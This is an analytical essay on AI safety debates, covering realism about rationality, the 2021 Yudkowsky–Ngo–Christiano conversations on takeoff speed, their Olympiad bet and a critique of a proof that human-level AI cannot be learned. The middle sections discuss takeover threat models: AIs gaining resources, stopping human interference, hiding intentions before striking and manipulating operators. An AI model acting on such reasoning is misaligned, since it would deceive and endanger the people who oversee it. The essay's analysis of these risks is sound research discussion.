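The essay grew out of an argument about morality. Ngo thought people could accept some contradictions among their moral intuitions, and a friend compared this to accepting as an axiom that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). The friend expected such contradictions to break the thinking of a much more intelligent mind. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be "weirdly modular", as humans are. Ngo's main evidence was that human minds, animal minds and neural networks are all messy. Humans cope with many problems they never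 evolved to solve. Ngo admitted that this counts in favour of realism, but a species can also thrive in a new habitat without having a fitness that anyone can calculate.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected that a particular case can be messy even when the general theory is simple. Physics can explain what kinds of continent a planet can have, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. In Kosoy's view, the human brain is like Africa, an arbitrary example of something that follows general laws. Ngo answered that a general theory of evolution does not help anyone build a better bird, and that a similar theory of intelligence might only yield truths such as "agents with more computing power do better in new environments", which are of little use for safety.

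Kosoy's best counterexample was cryptography. People used codes for thousands of years with almost no theory, but cryptographers can now show that many systems are secure as long as a few well-studied conjectures are true. This shows that theory can transform a messy practical field in which failures are serious. But cryptographers design their systems to fit the theory, whereas developers train neural networks without choosing how the networks will work inside.

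### Demski's review and Shah's three premises

Some of the sharpest criticism of the essay came from Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who supported the institute's research. In a review on LessWrong, where Ngo had published the essay, Demski wrote of the supposed crux, "I don't think it's my crux". Becoming a firm anti-realist about rationality would hardly change Demski's opinion of the research. Demski even thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but wanted a theory of agents comparable to the theory of evolution, from which biologists learned a great deal even though fitness is hard to calculate.

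Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that such a theory would be too imprecise to build on. A programmer who writes *x* + *y* in Python can ignore the machine code that does the addition, and the designers of that code can ignore the individual transistors, because each level almost never fails. Less precise theories support only fairly direct conclusions. Natural selection, for example, directly explains why overusing antibiotics produces resistant bacteria. Shah thought MIRI's theories were further removed from their goal, since they would have to improve machine learning, which would then have to produce safe AGI.

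*Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, arranges Shah's argument as three premises:

1. People can hardly ever use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Real AGI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of rationality.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

Demski would reject the claim that the theories must stay imprecise. Shah guessed that no theory precise enough to build on exists, while Demski apparently guessed that one does, and Demski accepted Shah's suggestion that this was the crux between them. Demski pointed out that biologists have already built on the concept of fitness in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Kosoy's arguments also count against the claim.

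Rice guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky would instead reject the claim that imprecise theories are too weak to build on. That guess fits Soares's reply to Dewey that a theory could be useful by improving engineers' judgement.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, questioned how far real AI is above the theories. Filan thought most of the levels were below the theories, in the programs and hardware that implement them, and that most of these levels were unproblematic. Engineers can also allow for errors, as they do when they design computers that keep working after some transistors fail. But Filan made an exception for machine learning, which lacks a good theory and was the level that worried Shah.

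Rice added a possible fourth step, that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to systems designed without it. This seems to me the strongest objection to MIRI's programme, because it holds even if Demski and Kosoy are right about rationality. A perfect theory of ideal reasoning would not by itself show what a particular trained network is doing.

### When a precise theory would matter

Rice tried to locate the disagreement more exactly under the username riceissa, in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020). The post describes three possible goals for the research: becoming less confused about reasoning, finding a theory precise enough to build an AI from scratch, and finding one that can predict what any given AI will do. Rice and Manheim later turned the post into a paper. By their account, MIRI's research is a top priority if AI safety matters, safety work on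 machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of these is true:

- even an imprecise theory of rationality would help align AGI;
- researchers can find a precise theory and use it to help align AGI;
- researchers can find a theory that predicts how arbitrary agents behave.

On this analysis, Ngo's question of whether rationality has a precise theory often doesn't affect whether MIRI's research should be a priority. If safety work on machine learning will succeed, MIRI's research is not the priority, even if rationality has a perfect theory. If that work will fail and a rough theory would help, MIRI's research is a priority even if no precise theory exists. This is close to Demski's position, and explains how Demski could find realism about rationality interesting but not decisive.

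Supporters also had different goals. Rob Bensinger of MIRI roughly accepted the first two, but did not expect that, when AGI first arrived, researchers would have a theory that could predict any AI. John Wentworth, a theorist in the same field, was mainly working towards such a theory. Ngo welcomed imprecise theories of intelligence but wanted researchers to look for them with more cognitive science and less mathematics and logic. By 2020, Ngo and MIRI disagreed more about how to find a theory than about whether to seek one.

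### Why Ngo moved towards realism

Ngo was already more hopeful about a precise theory in an interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. Ngo still said that nobody could define general intelligence exactly, but noted that the Industrial Revolution began before anyone had a precise concept of energy, and suggested that a precise concept of intelligence might also come later.

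The clearest reversal was Ngo's, in August 2025, in the discussion below Altair (2025), *Agent foundations*, a post about what kind of subject the study of idealised agents is. A critic of the field quoted an old argument of Ngo's, made in reply to an analogy with astronomy. According to the analogy, astronomers who expected planets to follow a simple mathematical rule were closer to the truth than those who expected only exceptions, even though their first rule was wrong. Ngo had answered that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that sociologists studying happiness would learn more from experiments than from elegant equations. Ngo told the critic that this position had since changed "dramatically" and was now very close to realism. Ngo also wanted researchers to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

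When asked for a step-by-step explanation, Ngo instead linked to a piece of writing as "the closest thing I have", and to another about replacing the usual distinction between alignment and capabilities research with one between science and engineering. *Defining alignment research* makes a similar distinction and argues that people should support research that helps them understand deep learning in a principled way.

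Ngo's later research suggests why Ngo became more confident that rationality has deep principles. It seeks a "scale-free" theory of agency, in which the same principles describe the competing drives within a person, the people in a company and the institutions of a country. Ngo finds the two leading theories inadequate. One treats an agent as maximising the average value of its outcomes. The other, active inference, treats an agent as predicting the world and acting to make its predictions come true, but Ngo thinks it cannot yet describe how goals within one mind compete and bargain. The modularity that Ngo once cited against a neat theory of rationality is now what the theory is meant to explain, so its principles would not be those of a single, perfectly consistent agent.

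The practical hope is to find such "subagents" inside neural networks, map each one's goals, and monitor them for signs of lying. Ngo imagines that the largest subagents might explain 80% of the variation in an AI's choices, and their parts 80% of what remains, for a total of 96%. These figures are only illustrative. One commenter expected current networks to be too messy to have this structure. Ngo would pursue the theory even without this application, reasoning that fundamental knowledge tends to be worth having. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* in 2026, Ngo said that an AI safety organisation's belief in "deep, principled theories of intelligence" had been a major reason for wanting to join it.

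### Research strategy and the size of the risk

Ngo's view and research programme changed together, which is some evidence that realism affects what people choose to work on. Demski expected no such effect. Shah's position was in between. Shah said that coming to believe in a theory of rationality comparable to the theory of evolution would be "a pretty significant update", but would not change Shah's mind about whether extra work by MIRI was more valuable.

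The link to p(doom) is much weaker. Both sides worried about existential risk and mostly argued over which research would reduce it. Dewey wrote that we should be very worried about catastrophe unless we have some account of an advanced AI that gives us confidence in its alignment. He gave numerical estimates of the usefulness of MIRI's research but not of the chance of extinction, so we cannot tell from the exchange whether realists gave higher estimates of risk.

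Dewey understood Soares and Yudkowsky to think catastrophe very likely without major progress on MIRI's problems. That follows only if safety requires a precise theory of rationality; the existence of one isn't enough. Someone who thinks such a theory exists, is necessary and will arrive too late should be very pessimistic, but someone who believes in the same theory and expects training on human feedback to be enough can be fairly relaxed. Dewey suspected that his deeper disagreement with MIRI might be more about the alternatives to these theories than about the theories themselves.

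Shah conceded that relying on experiments looks worse if AI will improve so abruptly that developers must get everything right beforehand, because they will have less evidence to learn from. Even then, Shah was not convinced that MIRI's approach was the right one.

### Forum threads and wikis as evidence

Forum threads preserve disagreements and corrections that a finished paper usually leaves out. Dewey published the assessment knowing that colleagues disputed parts of it, preferring to share an imperfect snapshot than to keep revising it in private. Shah realized midway through the exchange with Demski that one of them had been discussing evolution and the other reproductive fitness, and added notes to the earlier comments instead of rewriting them. Readers can therefore see which disagreements were real and which came from confusion over words.

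The question also changed during the dispute. Ngo first asked whether intelligence resembles momentum or fitness. In the discussion with Demski and Shah, the question became whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. By 2020 Ngo thought the core issue was how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence can teach us about the AGIs people worry about. Some of this was progress. Ngo admitted having confused how intelligence works with what it is. The two can be separated, just as engineers can work with voltage and current without knowing about electrons. But Filan concluded that the participants had also meant different things by "realism". Shah took denying it to mean that a theory of rationality would be about as exact as the theory of liberalism, while Demski had in mind population genetics, which is far more mathematical.

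The threads are poor evidence of how common each view is. People chose whether to take part, and when one commenter asked how many considered realism their own crux, rather than other people's, nobody gave a proper count. Much of the discussion was also private. Dewey's organisation, for example, had spent over 100 hours trying to write down more detailed versions of MIRI's case, including conversations with MIRI. A reader of Ngo's 2018 essay could also easily miss that Ngo announced a change of mind seven years later, in a comment on someone else's post.

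Issa Rice's wiki makes the debate easier to follow by linking each version of the question to the comment it came from. The page is openly unfinished, and Rice stops one step into a positive case for MIRI's research and wonders what "precise" means. It is also inconsistent about Shah, who in one place denies that a precise theory is possible and in another seems to doubt only that it would help. Rice and Manheim's 2022 paper is better organized but leaves some questions unsettled. It keeps Rice's definition of a precise theory as one that works across two or more levels, though Manheim had objected that what matters is knowing how much accuracy each level loses.

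Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the work on the grounds that it would produce a theory able to predict the behaviour of any AI. Some critics, apparently including Dewey, had mistakenly thought MIRI was promising such a theory.

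## The 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how hard it would be to align advanced AI. At the time, Ngo still doubted that rationality has a precise theory. Yudkowsky then argued with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, about the speed of AI progress. All three thought AGI was feasible and could be catastrophic. They disagreed about whether intelligence has a simple core, how suddenly AGI would transform the world, and how much anyone can learn about it from general arguments.

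The participants wrote to each other on Discord, a group chat service. Soares moderated the sessions between Ngo and Yudkowsky, calling breaks and sometimes asking one of them to paraphrase the other. Between sessions, Ngo summarised both positions in a shared document, where Yudkowsky and several onlookers added comments. MIRI (2021) published the exchange with Christiano on 22 November, ten weeks after it began. The editors corrected typos and moved a few messages, but removed almost nothing except some names.

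Like the forum threads about realism, the transcripts contain misunderstandings. Ngo first summarized Yudkowsky as predicting that alignment methods "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that he was describing the current course, not an inevitable failure, and Ngo changed the wording. Yudkowsky also asked readers not to present any argument as his main one, because he spent the most time on whatever the other person found hardest to accept.

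The conversations are long and repetitive. After the third session, Ngo understood Yudkowsky's views better but had not changed his own much. Yudkowsky also would not say which abilities he thought systems like GPT-3 lacked, in case that helped someone build AGI, so readers cannot check that part of his reasoning.

### The argument from goal-directed search

One of Yudkowsky's arguments for expecting disaster runs roughly as follows:

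1. A hard problem has a vast number of possible solutions, and nearly all of them fail. To solve it, a system must in effect search for actions that lead to a particular result. Yudkowsky called this *consequentialism*. A cat does it when it catches a mouse, even if no single part of its brain is obviously searching.
2. Hard problems contain many smaller ones. It is easier to learn one set of methods that works on all of them than a separate trick for each, so training will probably find the general methods first.
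3. General methods carry over to new tasks, as human brains did from stone handaxes to nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which would also learn to drive blue ones.
4. Instrumental convergence makes a powerful search dangerous, because plans for gaining resources or stopping people from interfering really do work.
5. Rewarding a system for good results does not ensure that it wants what its developers want. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.
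6. To survive, humanity needs someone to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act", which stops everyone else from building a lethal one. To show how much power this takes, Yudkowsky imagined microscopic machines that melt the world's AI chips. An AI that can invent such machines must be very good at general search, so it is dangerous by default.

Yudkowsky insisted on the words "by default". He accepted that safe designs were possible and imagined that a textbook from 100 years in the future would contain simple ones. But he expected the first developers of AGI to have only three months to two years before too many others could build it, and he thought a single mistake with a powerful system could be fatal. When Ngo asked how likely it was that some unexpected development would save humanity, Yudkowsky said less than 10%.

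Ngo wondered whether an AI would be safer if it only wrote plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky thought this might help slightly, but argued that a plan the AI chose because it leads to a certain real-world result could be just as deadly when humans follow it. He added that someone could turn the planner into an agent by connecting its output to a machine that acts on it.

The last step of the argument depends as much on politics as on intelligence. Ngo suggested that a weaker AI might be enough to monitor all AGI projects, or to produce evidence of danger that frightened governments into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought that monitoring every project was politically unrealistic and that frightening governments into slowing down would require superhuman manipulation, which he regarded as one of the most dangerous things to ask of an AI. Someone with more faith in governments could therefore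 accept his whole theory of search and still be much more hopeful.

### Ngo's objections

Ngo agreed that arbitrarily capable AIs would be very hard to align. But he expected a period before they arrived when AIs that were good at science, but not at taking over the world, could help researchers solve alignment. He thought an AI trained mostly to predict text or answer questions might understand the world better than any human and still be bad at pursuing goals over weeks or months. GPT-3 could do some reasoning but became incoherent when it ran for long. Human brains, unlike these AIs, evolved under conditions that rewarded seeking power.

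Yudkowsky doubted that training would separate the two abilities neatly. Ngo suggested that an AI might spend 99% of its effort on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI capable of designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time considering how to kill its operators. His reply is a good answer to Ngo's figures, but it doesn't show that training cannot reduce that 1% to nearly zero.

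Ngo's more general objection was that Yudkowsky trusted abstractions too much. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasised *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. AI then advanced a long way without it, because developers trained larger networks on more data. Yudkowsky admitted he had missed this possibility. He maintained that his argument was about what happens once an AI is smart enough, and that GPT-3 was a worse surprise for Hanson, who had expected AIs to need separate training in each domain. This defence doesn't answer Ngo's objection, because a correct argument can still give a poor forecast if something it leaves out happens first.

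They then discussed *expected utility theory*, in which an agent assigns a value to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky saw it as the ideal that every effective mind partly approximates. Ngo asked what new facts the theory had predicted. Yudkowsky replied that it predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. Ngo thought this too obvious to count. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and Ngo considered advance predictions almost the only reliable protection against this.

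Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general problem-solving processes, natural selection and human beings, so everyone has to reason from facts already known. He also asked whether Ngo had demanded advance predictions from Christiano, whose theory of gradual progress had no better record. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it is a reason to be less confident in both theories. Yudkowsky did say he was less sure of his view than of the laws of thermodynamics, but giving humanity less than a 10% chance of rescue is still very confident for a theory that rests largely on two examples.

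Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about what GPT-3 had learned. Yudkowsky described it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns and suspected that enlarging it alone would not produce AGI. Ngo thought that memorisation and general intelligence lie on a continuum. In his view, a network has to find what patterns from the real world have in common in order to store more of them, and it gradually builds a model of the world as it does so. Ngo acknowledged that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so this was an explanation after the fact.

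Ngo applied the same idea to human evolution. Yudkowsky took the large gap between chimpanzees and people as evidence that a small change in a brain's design can produce general intelligence. Ngo doubted that our basic way of thinking had changed much, since the two brains are very similar and the lineages separated fairly recently. Humans have larger brains, a range of small adaptations that help them learn from each other, and a rich culture to learn from. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo did not expect them to make a similar jump in ability later. But Beth Barnes, another participant, pointed out that predicting the world and influencing it might have more in common than chimpanzee social life and science do. If so, AI could still become dangerous quickly.

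### Gradual and abrupt change

Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that change would be gradual. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas doubling at 3% a year takes about 23 years. Christiano's "slow" scenario is therefore still an economic upheaval. Powerful AI also affects the world earlier in it than in the abrupt scenario.

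Christiano's central argument was that developers will build a slightly worse AI before they build an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse AI will already be extremely valuable. If a company could take over the world with an AI that costs a certain amount to train, another company would have had good reason to spend half as much six months earlier on one that could transform the economy. Competition for profits should therefore lead companies to build the intermediate systems. Christiano also argued that past AI applications had depended little on single key insights, and that AIs will be mediocre at improving themselves before they are great at it.

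Christiano did not think the chimpanzee comparison refuted this. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness in science or industry, so their uselessness is little evidence of how hard usefulness is to achieve. AI developers will aim for it directly, and what people deliberately optimise tends to improve steadily.

Yudkowsky replied that a small difference in technology can make an enormous difference in results. In his example of a nuclear chain reaction, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations if every 1,000 produce 999 new ones, but grow to about 22 billion if every 1,000 produce 1,001. He also pointed out that no cryptocurrency developed a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and achieved 10% of its transactions. He added that an AI has a reason to behave well if it can hide 95% of its intentions, but a reason to strike if it can hide all of them.

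Yudkowsky also expected little economic warning. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and builders knew how to make cheaper houses, but regulation delayed both. In his view, AI would face the same obstacles until it was powerful enough to ignore them, so world output would stay close to its usual trend until everyone died. He expected less than about five years between roughly human-level AGI and AI that could destroy the world.

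These examples show that abrupt change is possible, but they don't show that AI research has a threshold like the one in a reactor. Christiano's argument from profits also has a gap because it assumes companies can sell and deploy each intermediate system quickly. Shah thought Yudkowsky's point about regulation was fair and moved somewhat towards expecting a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, but was unsure how much this changed Shah's p(doom).

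Yudkowsky did not regard economic growth as a crux. He imagined AI doubling world output over four years before anyone built AGI, and concluded that "everyone still dies". A slower transition would reassure him only if people could use the time to solve alignment. The conversations fit part of the 2010 proposal about the intelligibility of intelligence. Yudkowsky believed intelligence had a simple core and expected abrupt change, while Ngo believed in a continuum and expected more gradual change. But changing someone's mind about speed would not necessarily change their estimate of the risk.

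### Which rules of thumb to trust

Both sides relied on heuristics, since neither had a proof. Christiano trusted trends and the usual history of technology, in which crowded fields progress through many small improvements. Yudkowsky looked for an underlying mechanism and asked where else it had appeared. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default without explaining why AI should resemble a competitive manufacturing industry more than it resembles human evolution or the first nuclear reactor.

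They also interpreted the same events differently. Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the world's best Go players, had broken the trend in computer Go. Christiano thought he was exaggerating the size of the jump. Who is right depends partly on whether one should extrapolate from the strength of Go programs or from the money and computing power that went into them.

Yudkowsky himself argued from history when the subject was politics. He expected governments to do about as little to prepare for AGI as they had done before the 2007 mortgage crisis. Ngo replied that many governments had imposed severe lockdowns during the Covid pandemic, which Yudkowsky admitted he had not foreseen. Ngo also thought that problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer, and that this helps explain why so many past predictions of doom failed.

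All three used both precedent and theory, but they disagreed about which precedents were relevant and when a theory should override them. Arguing in general terms did not settle this, which is one reason they looked for something to bet on.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on, because a bet would be useful only if they expected different things to happen soon. Yudkowsky suggested several developments that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano did not expect those either. They could have bet on economic growth, but if Yudkowsky was right, the bet would pay out only when the world was about to end.

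Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six very difficult problems. In November 2021 someone mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting a public challenge to win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky answered, "My probability is at least 16%". Christiano first gave a figure below 4%, then looked at past problems and medal thresholds and wrote, "Maybe I'll go 8%". He explained in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that his 8% covered the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem in any of them at 4%. They staked only their reputations as forecasters.

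In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that an AI had reached the gold-medal standard. Each system solved five of the six problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. There was some doubt about whether this satisfied the terms. The original challenge required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest, a requirement Yudkowsky had dismissed as a "foolish little real-world obstacle". In a clarification on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano also noted confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. The market eventually resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

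To see how much this should change an observer's mind, we can compare the probabilities that the two had given to what happened. This comparison is called the *likelihood ratio*:

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2.

The result therefore doubles the odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster. Someone who initially trusted the two equally should now favour him by two to one, and someone who favoured Christiano by ten to one should now favour Christiano by five to one. Doubling the odds is one "bit" of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. If we use Christiano's earlier figure of 4%, the result is two bits of evidence for Yudkowsky, so the score depends on which of Christiano's statements we count.

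Yudkowsky was less wrong than Christiano, but he also thought a gold medal was unlikely. If this result doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favor, it would take about seven independent results like it to move someone from even odds to 99% confidence in him. Even doubling is probably too much if the question is whose theory of intelligence is right, because neither had studied mathematical AI closely. One reader suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05 instead. Christiano agreed that people need not double their trust in Yudkowsky, and moved the suggestion that they should to a footnote.

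The exercise was unusually informative because Christiano said in advance how his estimates would change if he lost. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. He also said he would update less if AI won gold in only some years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

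But Christiano did not consider the bet a good test of the deeper dispute. Mathematical AI had almost no trend to extrapolate and had received little investment, so a sudden jump there would not refute the claim that crowded fields progress smoothly. He would have preferred a larger set of bets, including some on events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they could not find any clear disagreements that would be settled before the end of the world.

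### The Riemann hypothesis

Ngo had predicted that AIs would surpass humans at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still being far from general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was much more doubtful that an AI would design advanced nanomachines before then, and said it was no coincidence that nanomachines, unlike a proof, could change the fate of the world.

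The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a very tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

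Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a company producing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". Weapons normally use uranium enriched well beyond that level, so the comparison suggests a warning rather than an immediate catastrophe. His 2021 remark was compatible with this but had a different emphasis, as he used the hypothesis as an example of something AI might do before it became dangerous enough to end the world.

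He can fairly claim that progress was startlingly fast. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem (the set includes the Riemann hypothesis) by the end of 2026. As Williams notes, the proof came only six months after a language model first solved even a somewhat famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

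Ngo can claim that an AI helped to solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics without trying to take over the world. But Yudkowsky had also allowed for this in 2021, when he thought a "shallow mind" might prove a famous conjecture by combining a huge number of memorised patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Since both views allowed for this outcome, humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence for either.

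It is also unclear whether the proof came from a mind of that kind. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The length may be a sign of breadth without much depth, but a clumsy explanation can also contain a deep idea. Mathematicians will know more once they understand how the proof works. Williams points out that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

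Christiano's side can point to intermediate steps. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results in October. The same month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Slightly less capable systems came first, though by weeks or months instead of years. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2021 that people would be able to find precursors in hindsight however abrupt the change was, so their existence does little to decide between the two views. Christiano's original test is better, but it depends on whether the world economy doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which can't be determined from a proof about prime numbers.

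## A claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano argued about how AGI would arrive, but none of them doubted that people could build it. A group led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks that machine learning cannot produce it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical proof that learning human-like or human-level intelligence from data is intractable. The group is mainly concerned that mistaking AI systems for models of the mind harms cognitive science. But if the proof is sound, it would also go a long way towards settling whether people can build general intelligence with feasible computation.

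The group accepts *computationalism*, the view that human cognition is a form of computation, which implies that a program could in principle behave like a person. They even allow that this program may run quickly, but their proof is about how hard it is to find.

### Dr Ingenia's task

The proof starts with an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors or bias, and Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Real engineers work in worse conditions, mostly with text from the internet that lacks its original context.

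Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. They write each situation *s* as a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*. Dr Ingenia has enough memory for a program of length *K*, and must find a program no longer than that for an algorithm *A* such that

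Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the AI does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from *D*. On the right, |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| is the chance of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark and a person might give 20 of them. A random choice succeeds 2% of the time, so the AI has to do slightly better than 2%. Dr Ingenia's method only has to find such an AI with some small probability δ(*n*).

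Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed number *d*. With *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, an AI that is right 2.01% of the time would be good enough, and the method could fail in 9,999 attempts out of 10,000. The group made the requirements this weak on purpose, arguing that if even this task is intractable, building a truly human-like AI must be at least as hard.

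### From Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning

The proof is a *reduction*, a standard technique in computer science. The group shows that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could also use it to solve another problem that computer scientists already consider intractable.

That problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, has no special connection with human behaviour. Each example consists of a string of *n* bits and a one-bit label. The problem also supplies a number *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

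1. Some efficient program of length at most *k* always predicts the label correctly.
2. No program of length at most *k*, however slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* = *n*<sup>1−γ</sup> for some constant γ between 0 and 1.

The task is to decide which case holds. In the second case, even the best program is hardly better than tossing a coin. If *n* = 10,000 and γ = 0.5, its advantage is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though they are so different. Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on a widely believed but unproved assumption. It assumes that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP.

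If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, it would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set *K* = *k*, and run the method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on new examples and count how often it is right.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does clearly better than a coin toss, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise, answer that the second does.

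In the first case a perfect program exists, so each run has some chance of finding a program that beats a coin toss. If that chance is 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. In the second case no program of the permitted length can beat a coin toss by a noticeable amount, so none passes the test. The procedure would therefore be fast and almost always right, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

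### AGI and "decoys"

The group infers that learning may work for very simple situations, but scaling it up to the situations people deal with would take an astronomical amount of time and data. Van Rooij's example, reported by ScienceBlog, is conversation, in which people effortlessly use something they learned a year or half a lifetime ago. Olivia Guest, the second author, adds that humanity would run out of natural resources long before machine learning came close to matching this ability.

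They therefore reject the claim that AGI is inevitable. A search is bound to succeed in practice only if some method can find the target in a realistic time, and the theorem implies that no such method exists. They consider it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will resemble a human mind.

They say the same about single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each also applies to an unlimited range of situations. They also think engineers couldn't build a mind piece by piece, because quickly making the parts and quickly putting them together would be a fast way to make the whole, which the theorem rules out. But this second argument implies only that some part or the assembly must be infeasible. It doesn't show which, so most of the parts could still be within reach.

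The group calls current AI systems "decoys". It argues that because companies train these systems in a limited time, the systems must depart from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. On this view, anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough, and cognitive scientists who use decoys as models will get a distorted picture of the mind. The group would rather use the theory of computation to work out what minds could and could not do, without trying to build one. Some cognitive scientists are more optimistic about learning systems. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), for example, recommends learning-based models and more realistic experiments to understand cognition more completely.

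According to the 2024 paper, present systems don't meet even the theorem's own low standard, which is hard to believe. A phone keyboard suggests a plausible next word far more often than a random choice from the dictionary would. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because it concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, not how well a method works at any particular size, including the length of an ordinary conversation.

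### The change in what *D* means

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out the more basic problem that *D* changes meaning during the argument. *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr Ingenia, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time.

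The reduction depends on the second meaning. It applies Dr Ingenia's method to the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which may not resemble anything people do. A method that learns human behaviour very well might fail on those examples, in which case there is no contradiction.

The appendix to the 2024 paper defines AI-by-Learning as the task of learning any distribution of this kind, which is one way to make the theorem correct. But the theorem is then about a universal learner, and building AGI doesn't require one. The result is also not very surprising, since computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn from examples.

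Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. Chess players make legal moves, so a learner can ignore every distribution in which they don't. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a common misuse of worst-case results. Deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula is NP-hard in general, but easy when every condition in the formula mentions only two variables. So the general result does not show that a particular formula is hard. Similarly, the Ingenia Theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not that human behaviour is that distribution.

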